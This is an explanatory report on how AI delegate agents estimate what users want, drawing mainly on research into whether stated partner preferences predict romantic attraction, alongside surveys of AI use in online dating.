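# How AI agents can learn what users want when stated preferences predict choices poorly

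## Delegate agents and the three ways they learn preferences

A delegate agent is an AI system that makes or prepares choices for a particular user. It might compare flights and buy one, screen job offers, negotiate with a car dealer, or look through dating profiles for people worth meeting. Estate agents, headhunters and matchmakers have long done this kind of work, but software does it at far lower cost and can go through thousands of options where a person would sample a few dozen. To choose well, the agent needs an estimate of what the user wants, and people are often poor at supplying one. The best-known example comes from research on romantic attraction, where what people say they want in a partner only weakly predicts whom they like after meeting.

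In *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economic survey of AI agents in markets, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) write that an AI agent, like a human one, should be able to do the job, know the user's preferences, and act on them faithfully. This report focuses on the second requirement.

### How an agent with no aims of its own can serve a user badly

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, give the example of a traveller who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent buys it, and the itinerary includes an extremely long layover that the traveller would have wanted to avoid but never ruled out. If the ticket is nonrefundable, the traveller cannot undo the mistake.

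In the flight case, what the traveller said didn't match what the traveller wanted. This differs from the principal-agent problem in economics, in which a hired agent may pursue its own interests at the client's expense. The agent here has no stake in the layover.

Shahidi and colleagues point out that this gap can arise because the user can't state every preference fully or consistently, or because the agent misreads what the user did say. They expect agents to misread users less as models improve, but users may continue to have trouble stating their preferences. A good model can infer some unstated preferences, for instance that someone who hates recording audio for paid surveys will also hate recording video. But a guess based on travellers in general can be wrong for a particular traveller, such as a student with a free week and very little money.

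### Value, estimate and loss

A little notation makes the problem exact. Let u(x) be the value the user places on option x. The agent cannot observe u directly, so it holds an estimate, û(x), and picks the option that scores highest on that estimate. Call the agent's pick x̂ and the option the user would value most x*. The loss is

loss = u(x*) − u(x̂)

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that one flight costs $1,150 and takes 27 hours, and another costs $980 and takes 51 hours. The traveller would pay $15 to avoid each hour of travel. With travel time included, the first flight costs the traveller the equivalent of $1,555 and the second $1,745. An agent that counts only the fare buys the second flight, which saves $170 at the checkout but leaves the traveller $190 worse off than the first would have.

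If the traveller would instead pay only $5 to avoid each extra hour, the 24 extra hours cost $120, which is less than the saving on the fare. The same crude estimate then picks the right flight, and the traveller loses nothing. An agent can therefore be quite wrong about its user without doing harm, as long as its errors don't change which option ranks first. It needs to know the user well when the options are close or trade one good thing against another, but it can do without much other knowledge of the user.

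### Three kinds of preference

So far u has been a single quantity. In practice, researchers and engineers measure at least three things called preference, and the results can conflict.

A stated preference is what a person says they want, whether in a questionnaire, a profile, an instruction or a conversation. A revealed preference is what a person's choices imply they want, given the options they had. Experienced liking is how much a person likes an option after meeting or trying it.

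Suppose a user named Mara writes on a dating service's sign-up form that she wants someone ambitious and sporty. Over the next month she likes forty profiles, mostly of musicians with funny captions, few of whom seem sporty. She then goes on three dates and likes Tom best by far. He is a quiet surveyor who isn't ambitious or sporty and had no jokes in his profile, and she agreed to meet him mainly because he suggested a café on her street. An agent that searched using Mara's form would have passed him over, and so would one that copied her pattern of likes.

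Mara's likes depend on the options she had. If the app showed her thirty musicians for every ambitious runner, her likes are weak evidence of how she would choose between the two. Experienced liking also has limits. An enjoyable first date is some evidence about u, but Mara may care about things a first date cannot show, and it is not obvious that her enjoyment of Tom's company should override what she wrote beforehand.

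A delegate agent can build its estimate from three sources. It can take written instructions in advance, such as "no layover over four hours". It can observe choices, such as five years of past bookings, which may show that the traveller always pays extra to get home sooner. Or it can ask during the task, once it knows what is on offer: "The cheapest fare adds 24 hours and saves $170. Do you want it?" An agent may use all three, but it then has to combine different kinds of evidence. How much weight each source deserves is partly an empirical question. Ellis and Huang found that past choices were modestly more useful than written instructions when an AI predicted people's choices between lotteries.

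### Why partner choice is a demanding test

*Who Are We Recommending To?* (2026), a paper on recommender systems in a web full of agents, proposes as a rule of thumb that delegation works best when the user's preferences are explicit, the outcome is easy to check and the stakes are low. Booking the cheapest nonstop flight for a regular business trip meets these conditions, while planning a honeymoon or choosing a present for a close friend does not. Choosing a partner is even less suitable, because the preferences are hard to put into words, the outcome may take months to judge, and the stakes are high.

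Dating is a difficult case, but it is a useful test because stated preferences and actual liking can be measured separately. Researchers have recorded both what people say they want in a partner and how much those same people like someone they meet. Few airlines ask passengers during a trip how the itinerary compares with the one they had in mind.

Dating also differs from most purchases in ways that limit what the test can show. The other person has to be willing, and partners have more qualities that are hard to describe than most purchases do. A poor result for stated partner preferences therefore does not show that shoppers' stated preferences are a poor guide to what to buy.

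Shahidi and colleagues list dating among the markets where agents could help because the pool of candidates is so large. *Artificial Intelligence Clones* (Liang, 2025), a theoretical paper, examines whether a large pool makes up for a faulty estimate. In Liang's model, every person is a point in a space of personality attributes, and the user wants someone as close as possible. A platform builds an "AI clone" of each person, defined as their true position plus random error. The platform picks the candidate whose clone is nearest to the user's clone, but how good the match is for the user depends on the true distance between the two people. In the notation above, u is closeness between the people and û is closeness between their clones.

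Liang proves that some finite number of in-person meetings always gives a better expected match than a search over unlimited clones. In an example with a single attribute, everyone lies within distance 1 of the user, and each clone has an error with a standard deviation of 0.25. Even with unlimited clones, the expected distance to the platform's pick cannot fall below about 0.28, because a perfect match between two clones is partly luck. The best of three people met in person is closer, at an average distance of 0.25.

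Liang shows that with very many attributes, two meetings are enough to beat a platform of any size. This result depends on the model's assumptions. The model assumes that a meeting reveals compatibility perfectly, which real first dates do not. It also assumes that the total error in a clone grows with the number of attributes, while the true distances between the user and the candidates stay within a fixed limit. If the total error stayed fixed and small instead, a large enough platform could beat two meetings even with many attributes. A more robust finding is that past some point, more candidates cannot make up for a poor estimate, and only better information about the user or the candidates will help.

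### How people use AI in dating in 2026

Most AI in dating today helps users communicate rather than choose a partner. The most common use is to have a chatbot draft messages to possible matches and interpret the replies, according to ABC News' *AI chatbots hit the dating scene, becoming the lovelorn's modern-day Cyrano* (2026). Specialised apps such as Rizz, Winggg and YourMove AI suggest replies based on screenshots of a conversation, Scientific American reports. Bee, the assistant that the dating app Bumble released in 2026, can polish a profile or comment on a photo, according to Axios' *AI reshaping 1st dates* (2026). A drafting tool needs information about how its user talks, but not about whom the user would like.

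Services that propose matches do need that knowledge. Amata, in New York, arranges about 2,000 first dates a month, its spokesperson told Axios for *AI wants to be your wingman* (2026), and users who accept a pairing pay $20 for the date. Joey, a matchmaker from southern California, begins with a phone call in which its AI asks how much politics matters in a relationship, what time the caller woke up that morning, and how often they have spoken to their family that week. The last two questions are about behavior, and the answers may give a matchmaker information that the caller would not think to include in a list of wishes.

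Known, a San Francisco service, interviews its users by voice. South China Morning Post's *No more swiping?* (2026) follows one user, Marie Lansley, who spent roughly 15 minutes answering questions about her upbringing, personality and past relationships. Weeks later, the service sent her a match and a written argument that they were compatible. The stranger was not her type, and she was not keen to pay $15 to meet. She decided from a description, before any meeting, so her refusal doesn't establish that the prediction failed. She might have liked the person face to face.

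Agents that hold conversations for their users are the most ambitious form. Fortune (2024) reported that Whitney Wolfe Herd, Bumble's founder, had publicly described AI "concierges" that would date one another and report back on whom to meet. Bumble's product has so far been more modest, and in 2026 Wolfe Herd told Axios that the company would not use AI to replace human connection. Others have gone further. Liang notes that dating platforms have begun to simulate conversations between AI versions of their users, and Hindi (2026), in *Can AI improve your dating life?*, cites a WIRED report on agents that interact on users' behalf to find compatible friends, colleagues and partners.

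Public opinion follows roughly the same order. Match Group, which owns Tinder and Hinge, surveyed about 1,000 US singles aged 18 to 39 for *AI Is Everywhere. Romance is Still Off-Limits* (2026). It found that 64% could see AI helping their dating lives, while 47% took a negative view of AI in romantic contexts. The most popular tasks were keeping a conversation going and building a stronger profile, at 27% each. Some singles are also open to letting AI do part of the choosing. In an earlier Match study, 44% were interested in having AI filter their matches, according to Global Dating Insights' *Use of AI in Online Dating Surges 300%*.

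### Sending an agent and receiving one

An agent that messages people for its user is useful only if they are willing to reply. *Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems* (Leshchikova, Zaytsev and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 2,617 active users of the dating platform Fledge.Love, about nine in ten of whom answered in Russian. Respondents saw mockups of an agent that would message their matches for them, with settings for its tone and for whether it could start conversations. One question asked how they would feel if the agent talked with a potential partner while they were away. Another asked the same people how they would feel if someone else's agent responded to them.

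Many more people wanted to send an agent than to engage with someone else's. Of the respondents, 40.7% rated sending their own agent above engaging with another person's, and 2.1% did the reverse. The most common single pattern, at 36.1%, was to reject both. The researchers estimate from a statistical model of the answers that the average chance of a full yes is 38% for sending and 12% for engaging. Counting "might" as half a yes raises these figures to 50% and 26%. If users contacted one another at random, only 4% to 13% of the possible contacts would pair someone who sends an agent with someone who engages with it.

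About a quarter of respondents are what the researchers call asymmetric delegators. Nearly all of them would or might try their own agent, but only 10% would fully engage with one that contacted them. Women were less receptive both to using an agent and to being contacted by one, so agents sent by men to women would be the least welcome. Interest was higher among people upset about stalled matches and lower among those whose matches already turned into conversations.

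The size of the gap is somewhat uncertain. The two questions differ in wording as well as in role, which may explain part of the difference. The respondents were volunteers from a single platform, and *Two-sided receptivity to conversational AI agents in online dating* (Leshchikova, Kuskova and colleagues, 2026) discloses that two of the researchers work for the company that runs it. Those two helped to design and run the survey, while the university researchers did the analysis. Most importantly, respondents stated preferences about a product they had seen only in mockups. Their behavior when an agent actually writes to them could differ in either direction.

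Even a much smaller gap would matter for a delegate agent. About six in ten respondents chose one of the two answers that rejected contact with another person's agent. An agent might estimate its user's taste perfectly, find the right person, and still lose the date by writing the first message itself. In dating, unlike in a flight search, the value of an option depends partly on how the agent pursues it.

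## What partner studies found about stated preferences

A delegate agent looking for a partner on someone's behalf would most naturally start from that person's own list of desirable traits. Psychologists call these ideal partner preferences and have measured them for about 80 years, usually by asking people to rate how desirable traits such as intelligence or attractiveness are in a partner. They started comparing these ratings with how people feel about actual partners only about 25 years ago.

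The partner studies test predictive validity, which is how well an earlier measure predicts a later judgement or choice. For example, Mara, the dating-app user, asked for someone ambitious and sporty. If her form has predictive validity, those traits should increase her liking for the people she meets more than they increase other people's liking.

### Speed-dating at Northwestern

For *Sex Differences in Mate Preferences Revisited*, Eastwick and Finkel (2008) recruited 163 Northwestern University undergraduates, 81 of them women, for speed-dating events. In an online questionnaire 6 to 13 days beforehand, the students rated how important three kinds of trait were in an ideal partner: physical attractiveness, earning prospects, and personable qualities such as being fun or trustworthy. They also rated how much each would matter when they decided whether to see a speed-date again.

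At the event, each student went on 9 to 13 four-minute dates. After each date, they rated the other person on the same traits and recorded how much desire and chemistry they had felt. They later said yes or no to each person online, and pairs who had both said yes could message each other. Over the next 30 days, most students filled in a series of short questionnaires about these matches and anyone else who interested them.

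Men said they cared more about looks than women did, and women said they cared more about earning prospects, as in decades of earlier surveys. Neither difference appeared in their romantic interest in the people they met. A date's attractiveness correlated with romantic interest at .43 for men and .46 for women, and earning prospects did at .19 for men and .16 for women. Both gaps between men and women were too small to distinguish from zero, and both were in the opposite direction to the stated preferences.

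An agent serves one user, though, so comparing individuals is more useful to it than comparing the sexes. Because every student had about a dozen dates, Eastwick and Finkel could calculate how strongly each trait predicted that student's interest. The figure for attractiveness would be high for a man who wanted to see again all the women he found attractive and few of the others. The researchers then compared these figures with what the students had said mattered to them.

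The comparison produced 72 correlations by combining three kinds of trait, three measures of interest, four sets of stated preferences and two ways of scoring them. Two were significantly positive and one significantly negative, about what chance would produce. Eastwick, Luchies and colleagues (2014), in *The Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preferences*, later put the average correlation at .03.

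Careless answers don't seem to explain why stated preferences predicted choices poorly. Students who rated earning prospects highly before the event tended to do so again a month later, with a correlation of .53. The figures from the dates were also consistent, since attractiveness usually predicted a student's sense of chemistry if it strongly predicted that student's desire.

However, a study of 163 people would miss a true correlation of .15 about half the time. A figure based on a dozen short dates is also noisy, and noise pulls correlations toward zero. Eastwick and Finkel add that the students had to meet everyone in the room, and that preferences may have more influence when people can choose whom to approach.

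A study of breakfast cereals partly answers the worry about noise. Eastwick asked people how much they ideally liked sweet cereals, then had them rate ten familiar brands for sweetness and liking, as he and his colleagues recount in their review. Stated and actual preferences correlated at .65. When he used nearly the same method with ten opposite-sex acquaintances instead of cereals, the correlation was about −.03. Ten ratings per person are evidently enough to detect a preference that people can report accurately.

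### Before a meeting, after it, and in a relationship

Stated preferences predict attraction better when people judge someone they haven't met. In a 2009 study that the same review describes, participants rated how attractive they found 12 qualities and then judged 98 photographs. The correlation between their stated preferences and the qualities that attracted them in the photographs averaged .18. It was .35 for thinness, which is easy to see in a picture.

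In 2011 Eastwick, Finkel and Alice Eagly tested whether a meeting changes this. Participants first reported which traits mattered most and least to them in a partner. Several weeks later, they came to a laboratory and read a profile of someone presented as another participant, who was actually working for the researchers. The profile listed three traits, two of which were among the participant's most important in one condition and among the least important in the other. Participants were more interested in the person when the profile matched their ideals.

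The participant and the other person then spent four or five minutes taking turns describing pictures. The researchers had scripted the other person's lines so that the conversation would neither confirm nor contradict the profile. When participants rated their interest again, their ratings no longer depended on whether the profile had matched their ideals. A second experiment gave the same result, apparently because people reinterpreted the traits once they had met the person.

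These experiments show that a description matching someone's stated preferences no longer makes the person described more attractive after the two meet. The traits themselves may still affect attraction, but the experiments couldn't test this because the script kept participants from finding out whether the person really had them. On an ordinary date, Mara might learn that a man who calls himself ambitious has been planning the same business for nine years without starting it.

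The third study in the 2011 paper followed middle-aged adults over time. People felt more positive about a current partner who fitted their overall pattern of ideals, but the fit made no difference among people who rated someone they merely desired.

The 2014 review added a meta-analysis of 97 studies covering speed-dates, acquaintances, dating couples and marriages. It used sex as a rough proxy for stated preferences rather than testing each person's own ideals, since men on average say they value looks more and women say they value earnings more. Eastwick and colleagues found that a partner's attractiveness correlated with romantic feelings at about .40 for both sexes, and earning prospects at about .10. The differences between men and women in these correlations were around .03 and not significant.

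By 2014, the evidence suggested that people's ideals predict how much they like someone they have only read about or a partner they already have, but not someone they have just met. The finding about existing partners depended on a statistic that later proved misleading.

### Four ways to test whether ideals predict liking

Researchers have used four main tests, and some of the disagreement in this field comes from the choice between them.

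The simplest measure is the ideal-trait correlation, which shows whether people who want more of a trait have partners with more of it. It doesn't include how much people like their partners, so it cannot show whether having a partner who matches their ideals makes them happier.

The raw pattern metric is the correlation between a person's ideals and their partner's traits across a whole list of traits. Researchers usually find that people with higher correlations like their partners more. But the psychologists Wood and Furr pointed out that nearly everyone wants a loyal partner more than a quarrelsome one, and that most partners are more loyal than quarrelsome. A high raw correlation may therefore mean only that the partner has good qualities. Eastwick and Finkel accept this point in *ideal partner preference faqs*, a web page of replies to critics, and call the earlier findings from the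 raw metric, including their own, inconclusive.

The corrected pattern metric removes what everyone shares. The researcher first subtracts each trait's average from the ratings, so that what remains is how this person's ideals differ from other people's and how this partner differs from other partners:

r = correlation, across traits, of (ideal − average ideal) with (partner's trait − average partner's trait)

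z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

liking = b₀ + b₁z + error

The second line is the Fisher transformation, which stretches out correlations near 1 and −1 to make them better suited to regression. The coefficient b₁ is the effect of interest.

The level metric takes one trait at a time:

liking = b₀ + b₁(ideal) + b₂(trait) + b₃(ideal × trait) + error

Here b₂ is how much the trait raises liking for someone with average ideals, and b₃ is how much stronger that effect becomes as the ideal rises. If b₃ is zero, a sporty partner is equally appealing to people who asked for one and people who didn't.

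An invented example shows why the correction matters. Nadia rates four traits in an ideal partner from 1 to 11, then rates her boyfriend Omar on the same traits.

| Trait | Average ideal | Nadia's ideal | Difference | Average partner | Omar | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 10 | 11 | +1 | 9 | 10 | +1 |
| Funny | 9 | 8 | −1 | 8 | 9 | +1 |
| Ambitious | 8 | 9 | +1 | 7 | 6 | −1 |
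| Religious | 5 | 4 | −1 | 4 | 3 | −1 |

The raw correlation between Nadia's ideals (11, 8, 9, 4) and Omar's traits (10, 9, 6, 3) is high, at .86, mostly because loyalty is near the top of everyone's list and religion near the bottom. The corrected metric uses only the two columns of differences. Their row-by-row products are +1, −1, −1 and +1, which add up to zero, so the corrected correlation is zero. Omar is loyal, which Nadia especially wants, but he is less ambitious than most partners, and she wants more ambition than most people do.

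Suppose she had met Karim, who scores 10, 7, 8 and 4. He fits what is distinctive about her ideals much better, and the corrected correlation rises from 0 to .90, while the raw correlation rises only from .86 to just under 1.

### The 43-country study

Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues (2024) ran all four tests on the same data in *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching*. They surveyed 10,358 people from 43 countries in 22 languages. The study was a registered report, so reviewers approved the design and analysis before data collection began, and nobody could pick the most favorable metric afterwards.

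Each participant rated 35 traits in an ideal partner and then rated a real person on the same traits. People in a relationship rated their current partner, and single people rated the person they would most like to have a relationship with. Participants also reported their feelings about that person on six items, such as whether they were romantically interested and whether this was the first person they would turn to with a problem.

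The table gives the effects in standardized units. It also includes the normative match, which measures how well a partner fits the average participant's ideals.

| Test | Everyone | In a relationship | Single |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal-trait correlation (average) | .33 | .34 | .32 |
| Raw pattern metric | .37 | .38 | .32 |
| Normative match | .37 | .39 | .32 |
| Corrected pattern metric, alone | .19 | .17 | .19 |
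| Corrected pattern metric, beside normative match | .11 | .09 | .13 |
| Level metric (average) | .04 | .03 | .05 |

The corrected effect of .19 is modest but clearly above zero, which contradicts the strongest reading of the speed-dating results. The match between a partner and a person's distinctive ideals accounts for 3.6% (.19 squared) of the variation in people's feelings. If two participants are picked at random, the one whose partner better fits their distinctive ideals will also feel more positively about their partner about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

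The raw and normative rows are nearly identical, so Eastwick and colleagues could predict how much people liked their partners about as well from the average person's ideals as from each person's own. When they put the normative match and the corrected metric into one equation, the normative match still had an effect of .34, while the corrected metric's effect fell to .11.

Stated preferences for single traits predicted liking even less well. On average, a trait raised liking by .27 for someone with average ideals. The level metric was .04, so the trait's effect would be about .31 for someone whose ideal was one standard deviation above average and about .23 for someone one standard deviation below. Detecting a difference that small takes roughly 4,475 people, far more than any earlier study had. The 2008 study, with 163 students, had almost no chance of finding an effect of this size.

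The study also found that ideals predicted feelings about as well for single people as for couples, which contradicted part of the earlier account. Eastwick and colleagues suggest that ideals had seemed to predict better in established relationships because researchers who studied couples tended to use the raw pattern metric, while those who studied first attraction tended to test one trait at a time.

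### What people got wrong about looks and money

The same data show which traits people misjudge. Eastwick and colleagues ranked the 35 traits once by how desirable participants said each trait was and once by how strongly it predicted participants' feelings about the person they rated.

Both sexes underestimated the importance of looks, women more than men. Women ranked "attractive", "sexy" and "nice body" 18th, 23rd and 28th, but these traits ranked 8th, 5th and 17th as predictors of women's feelings, an average error of 13 places. Men's average error on the same traits was six places. For earning potential, the researchers used "ambitious", "financially secure" and "good job". Women overestimated the importance of these traits by about four places, and men underestimated it by about four.

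Attractiveness and earning potential were each almost equally strong predictors for men and women. Among heterosexual participants, the effect of attractiveness was .46 for men and .45 for women, and the effect of earning potential was .27 for men and .28 for women. Among the other traits, being a good lover rose from 12th in participants' stated rankings to 1st as a predictor, while being a good listener fell from 5th to 14th.

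Affection may explain some of these apparent errors. Being in love probably makes people find their partner sexier, which would move "sexy" up the second list even if sexiness did little to cause the attraction.

### Why this was not a test of first meetings

An agent that arranges a first date needs to know whether the user will like a stranger, but participants in the 43-country study rated someone they had already chosen. This was either their partner or the person they most wanted, and those in a relationship had been together for 6.3 years on average. If their ideals had influenced whom they chose, most of that influence came before the study.

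The participants also supplied all the data themselves in one survey, without their partners. If a happy boyfriend sees his girlfriend as more adventurous than she is because he always wanted someone adventurous, the match will look better than it is. Eastwick and colleagues expect the effects to shrink if partners describe themselves, and suggest .10 as a cautious guess for the corrected metric.

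One of the traits was the partner's level of education, which is harder to misjudge through wishful thinking. Its level metric was .06 in the full sample, no smaller than the average for the other traits, so wishful perception probably isn't the full explanation.

More recent work gives another reason to doubt ratings from a single survey. Eastwick and Joel (2025), in *How Do People Feel About Mates?*, describe a deliberately meaningless questionnaire with items such as "The daffodil in my relationship is close to ideal". People who scored higher on it were also more satisfied and committed, and their relationships improved more over time. They seem to have answered from a general sense of how their relationship was going. The items were about relationships rather than a partner's traits, but good feelings about a relationship could similarly influence trait ratings.

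A survey cannot show that people's ideals for a partner cause anything. *Experimental Tests of the Role of Ideal Partner Preferences in Relationships* (2025) introduces a way to manipulate these ideals by pairing a trait with positive experiences. One trait, "Reditry", is invented, so participants could not have had an opinion of it beforehand.

### The case for taking ideals more seriously

Critics of the speed-dating research argue that it sampled too narrow a range of people. Someone who says that a steady income matters may mean that they would never date a person without one, and may not care how much anyone earns beyond that. Nearly all students at a selective university meet that minimum, so income would appear not to matter in a study of them, even if it would matter a great deal in a group that included people who fell short.

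In 2013 Norman Li and colleagues ran studies that included potential partners with very low levels of a trait. In one study, participants met one person of low attractiveness and one of moderate attractiveness (about 2.4 and 4.4 on a 7-point scale). In another, one potential partner had a low-status job and the other was a college student. The expected differences between men and women appeared and were large. Li and colleagues concluded that preferences for looks and status show up mainly between low and moderate levels.

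Eastwick and Finkel reply that the studies used too few potential partners, with eight people in the attractiveness study and 24 in the earnings study. When only two people represent a condition, one unusually charming man can create a difference unrelated to his looks. Eastwick and Finkel say replications with 40 or 50 people per condition would persuade them.

They also point out that the attractiveness ratings in one of their speed-dating studies covered almost the full scale. They concede more on earning prospects, since about three-quarters of the ratings at their college events were above the midpoint. But they respond that the 2014 meta-analysis included representative samples with data on people's actual incomes.

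The reply weakens Li's evidence more than it weakens the idea of a firm minimum. Representative samples of couples include people with low incomes, but they leave out those whom someone turned down for that reason. The 43-country study has the same limitation, because its main analysis covers only participants' partners and the people they most desired. A small effect in such data is compatible with people having already ruled out anyone below a firm minimum. A user's statement about what they would rule out could therefore be more useful to an agent than these averages suggest, although Li's studies are too small to establish this.

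Early evidence also suggests that people pair up with partners who fit their stated ideals more closely. In *Initial Evidence that Individuals Form New Relationships with Partners*, Campbell, Chin and Stanton (2016) recorded single people's ideals on 38 traits, followed them for five months, and recruited the new partners of 38 of them. Because participants stated their ideals while single, they could not have adjusted them to suit a partner they already had. The ideal-trait correlations in the 43-country study are consistent with this finding. All 35 were positive, and the largest, for being religious, was .57.

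In *Best Practices for Testing the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference-Matching*, Eastwick, Finkel and Simpson (2019) argue that a correlation between people's ideals and their partners' traits doesn't show that ideals guide selection. A proper test must also measure how people evaluate their partners. Eastwick and Finkel give some other explanations for the correlation, such as that people tend to live near others who resemble their ideal, or move to places where such people live. For example, a devout woman who meets most of her friends at church will probably marry a religious man even if religion has no effect on which men she likes.

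Both sides could be right about different stages. In the 2011 experiments, people's ideals affected their interest in a profile, so people may use their ideals to decide whom to meet. Their partners would then resemble those ideals to some extent, even if the ideals had no influence after the first conversation. An agent that chooses whom its user meets would work at this first stage. It could reproduce the user's own filtering quite well without improving the user's chances of liking the people it selects.

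Some critics have tried a more direct measure, asking people how closely someone matches their ideals. When Garth Fletcher and colleagues did this in 2014, the answers strongly predicted attraction. But another team found that when the question is about attractiveness, the answers correlate at about .90 with ratings of how attractive the person is. Eastwick and Finkel conclude that people are just rating the trait a second time, which is hard to dispute given such a high correlation.

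### When people state their ideals months in advance

The best evidence for both sides comes from a separate part of the 43-country project. Eastwick and colleagues asked 1,585 people in the United States about their ideals, then asked them about three and a half months later how they felt about a partner or the person they most desired. The delay makes this study closer to an agent's position, since a user typically fills in a form well before meeting anyone.

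The corrected pattern effect was .24 both for the 189 people who were single at first and later started a relationship and for the 709 who had the same partner throughout. The ideals people stated before a relationship began therefore predicted how they felt once they were in it, which is evidence against the view that stated ideals are meaningless.

For the 687 people who were single both times, the effect was .01. They rated someone they wanted but were not with, and their earlier ideals did not predict how much they wanted that person. But the effect was .19 for single people in the international sample, who gave their ideals and their feelings in the same survey.

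Eastwick and colleagues offer two possible explanations but do not choose between them. People who stayed single may have gone through rejections that changed their ideals. Or single people may see a desired person as matching their ideals only when they have just been thinking about those ideals. If the second explanation is right, some of the .19 comes from filling in both questionnaires at once, and an agent working from an old questionnaire could not count on that part. The group of new couples is also small, so the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between about .10 and .37.

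### How much a list of ideals tells an agent

An agent learns the least about a particular user from the traits that people most often ask for. In the 43-country study, loyalty had the highest average rating, 10.1 out of 11, and participants differed little on it, so an agent could usually assume that its user wants someone loyal. Being religious averaged 4.8, and people disagreed widely about it. It also had the largest level metric of any trait, at .13, compared with an average of .00 for warm and trustworthy qualities. Extraversion, another trait on which tastes vary, had a level metric of .07. A sign-up form would be more useful if it asked about traits like these instead of kindness and humor.

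Even good questions about preferences may not improve predictions much. Eastwick and Joel distinguish what people like on average from what some people like more than others do. Researchers often find that people respond differently to the same quality, but they can rarely predict who will respond in which way. Effects that do predict these differences tend to be small, and they replicate less often than average effects.

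A matchmaking agent would mostly need to predict one person's liking for another beyond how much the first likes people in general and how much people in general like the second. Psychologists call this a relationship effect. Relationship effects make up more than half of the variation in romantic feelings, according to work that Eastwick and colleagues cite, and they estimate that how well a partner matches someone's ideals across all 35 traits may explain 2% to 4% of these effects. An agent can therefore learn from a user's stated ideals to avoid people whom few users would like, and perhaps to respect a strong view about religion, but it has little basis for predicting which of the remaining candidates this user will like.

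## How well attraction can be predicted before people meet

Before two people meet, an agent could collect more than their stated ideals. Dating services also ask about personality, values and past relationships, and an agent that can read its user's messages could learn far more. Some of this information might predict whom the user will like, even though stated ideals hardly do. To find out, researchers have to separate relationship effects, meaning one person's particular liking for another, from how much each person tends to like others and how much others tend to like them.

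### Splitting a rating into its parts

Psychologists do this with the social relations model, which treats person i's liking for person j as a sum:

liking of i for j = μ + aᵢ + pⱼ + rᵢⱼ + error

Here μ is the average liking across all pairs. The actor effect, aᵢ, is how much more or less i likes people than the average person does. The partner effect, pⱼ, is how much more or less people like j than they like the average person. The relationship effect, rᵢⱼ, is the liking specific to this pair.

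In this invented example, three women rate three men from 1 to 9 after short dates.

| | Tom | Ben | Luis | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 8 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Ines | 5 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Priya | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Average | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Ines's average is two points above the overall average of 5, so her actor effect is +2. Ben's partner effect is +1. The model therefore predicts that Ines will give Ben 5 + 2 + 1 = 8. She gave him 9, so the relationship effect is +1. Mara and Tom are both average, so the model predicts a 5. Mara gave him 8, so the relationship effect is +3, the largest in the table.

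The same rating can be lower than the model predicts for one pair and higher for another. Ines gave Tom a 5, which is two points less than predicted, while Priya gave Ben a 5, which is one point more than predicted.

An agent choosing for Mara can ignore her actor effect, because it adds the same amount to her rating of every candidate and cannot change their order. Partner effects do change the order, but they can put the wrong man first. An agent that knew exactly how popular each man was, and nothing else, would send Mara to Ben, whom she rated 4, rather than Tom, whom she rated 8.

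With a single rating per pair, researchers can't tell a relationship effect from random error, so they ask several questions about each date and look for what the answers have in common. Joel, Eastwick and Finkel did this with two groups of speed-daters in *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* (2017). Actor effects accounted for 12% to 14% of the variation in desire, partner effects for 23% to 26%, relationship effects for 31% to 36%, and error for the rest. By these figures, once error is excluded, relationship effects make up between 54% and 62% of the variation in a single user's desire for different candidates. Luo and Zhang's speed-dating study, *What leads to romantic attraction* (2009), also found all three effects.

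### More than 100 questions, and no prediction of who likes whom

Joel and her colleagues then tried to predict each component from what people had reported before the dates. Their first sample was the 163 students from the 2008 speed-dating study, and the second was 187 students from similar events in 2007. Everyone filled in a 30-minute questionnaire one to two weeks beforehand. It covered personality, well-being, values, attitudes to casual sex, how attractive and warm people considered themselves, and their ideals for a partner. The researchers used 182 measures from the first sample and 112 from the second.

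They analysed the answers with random forests, a machine-learning method that combines thousands of decision trees. A decision tree splits the data by one answer after another, for example separating extraverted women from the rest and then splitting each group by the man's self-esteem. The method builds each tree from a random part of the data and tests it on cases the tree has not used. It can therefore find that one kind of person likes another kind without anyone proposing the combination first.

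The researchers scored the predictions by the share of variation they explained:

share explained = 1 − (average squared error of the predictions) / (variance of the actual scores)

A perfect model scores 100%, a model that always predicts the average scores zero, and a model that does worse than that scores below zero. Joel and her colleagues also trained models on the first sample and tested them on the second, using the 87 measures the samples shared.

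| Predicted from the questionnaires | Share explained within a sample | Correlation with actual scores in the new sample |
|---|---|---|
| How much a person desires others in general | 4% to 18% | .19 |
| How much others in general desire a person | 7% to 27% | .26 |
| A man's desire for a particular woman | −4.6% to −0.2% | −.06 |
| A woman's desire for a particular man | −2.7% to 1.3% | .02 |

The questionnaires helped predict who would be popular, but not relationship effects. They helped with popularity largely because people who called themselves attractive were people others also found attractive.

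The researchers checked whether the method was at fault. They made artificial data in which desire depended on combinations of one person's preferences and another's traits, and the random forests found those combinations. They also gave the method students' ratings from straight after each date, on matters such as chemistry and the other person's intelligence. These explained 16% to 29% of the variation in relationship effects, which shows that the effects were more than noise. This second check is limited evidence for the method, though, because chemistry and desire are nearly the same thing and students rated both within two minutes.

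Two limits of the study matter more. Each sample had only about 1,000 dates, too few to detect a relationship effect if it is the sum of hundreds of tiny influences. The 43-country study suggests that the influence of any one stated ideal is that small. Nearly all the students were also about 20 and went to the same university, so the study could not show the effect of large differences in age, religion or social background. Joel and colleagues expect such differences to predict some relationship effects in a more varied group, since 20-year-olds mostly prefer other 20-year-olds to 40-year-olds. An agent can use facts like these, but most dating sites already filter on them.

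### Following possible partners for seven months

Four minutes may be too short for people's lasting characteristics to influence whom they like. Eastwick, Joel and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting romantic interest during early relationship development*, therefore followed 208 single first-year students from October to April. The students first answered questions about 159 of their own characteristics. Every three weeks, they named the two people they most wanted a relationship with and kept rating everyone they had already named. They made 7,179 reports about 1,065 potential partners, of whom only 112 became dating partners.

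The students also rated each potential partner on 30 measures, such as how attractive and how interested the person seemed. These ratings explained about 36% of the variation in initial romantic interest. The students' own characteristics explained about 11%, but this figure fell to 3% or less in a stricter test, with predictors chosen on one part of the data and tested on another.

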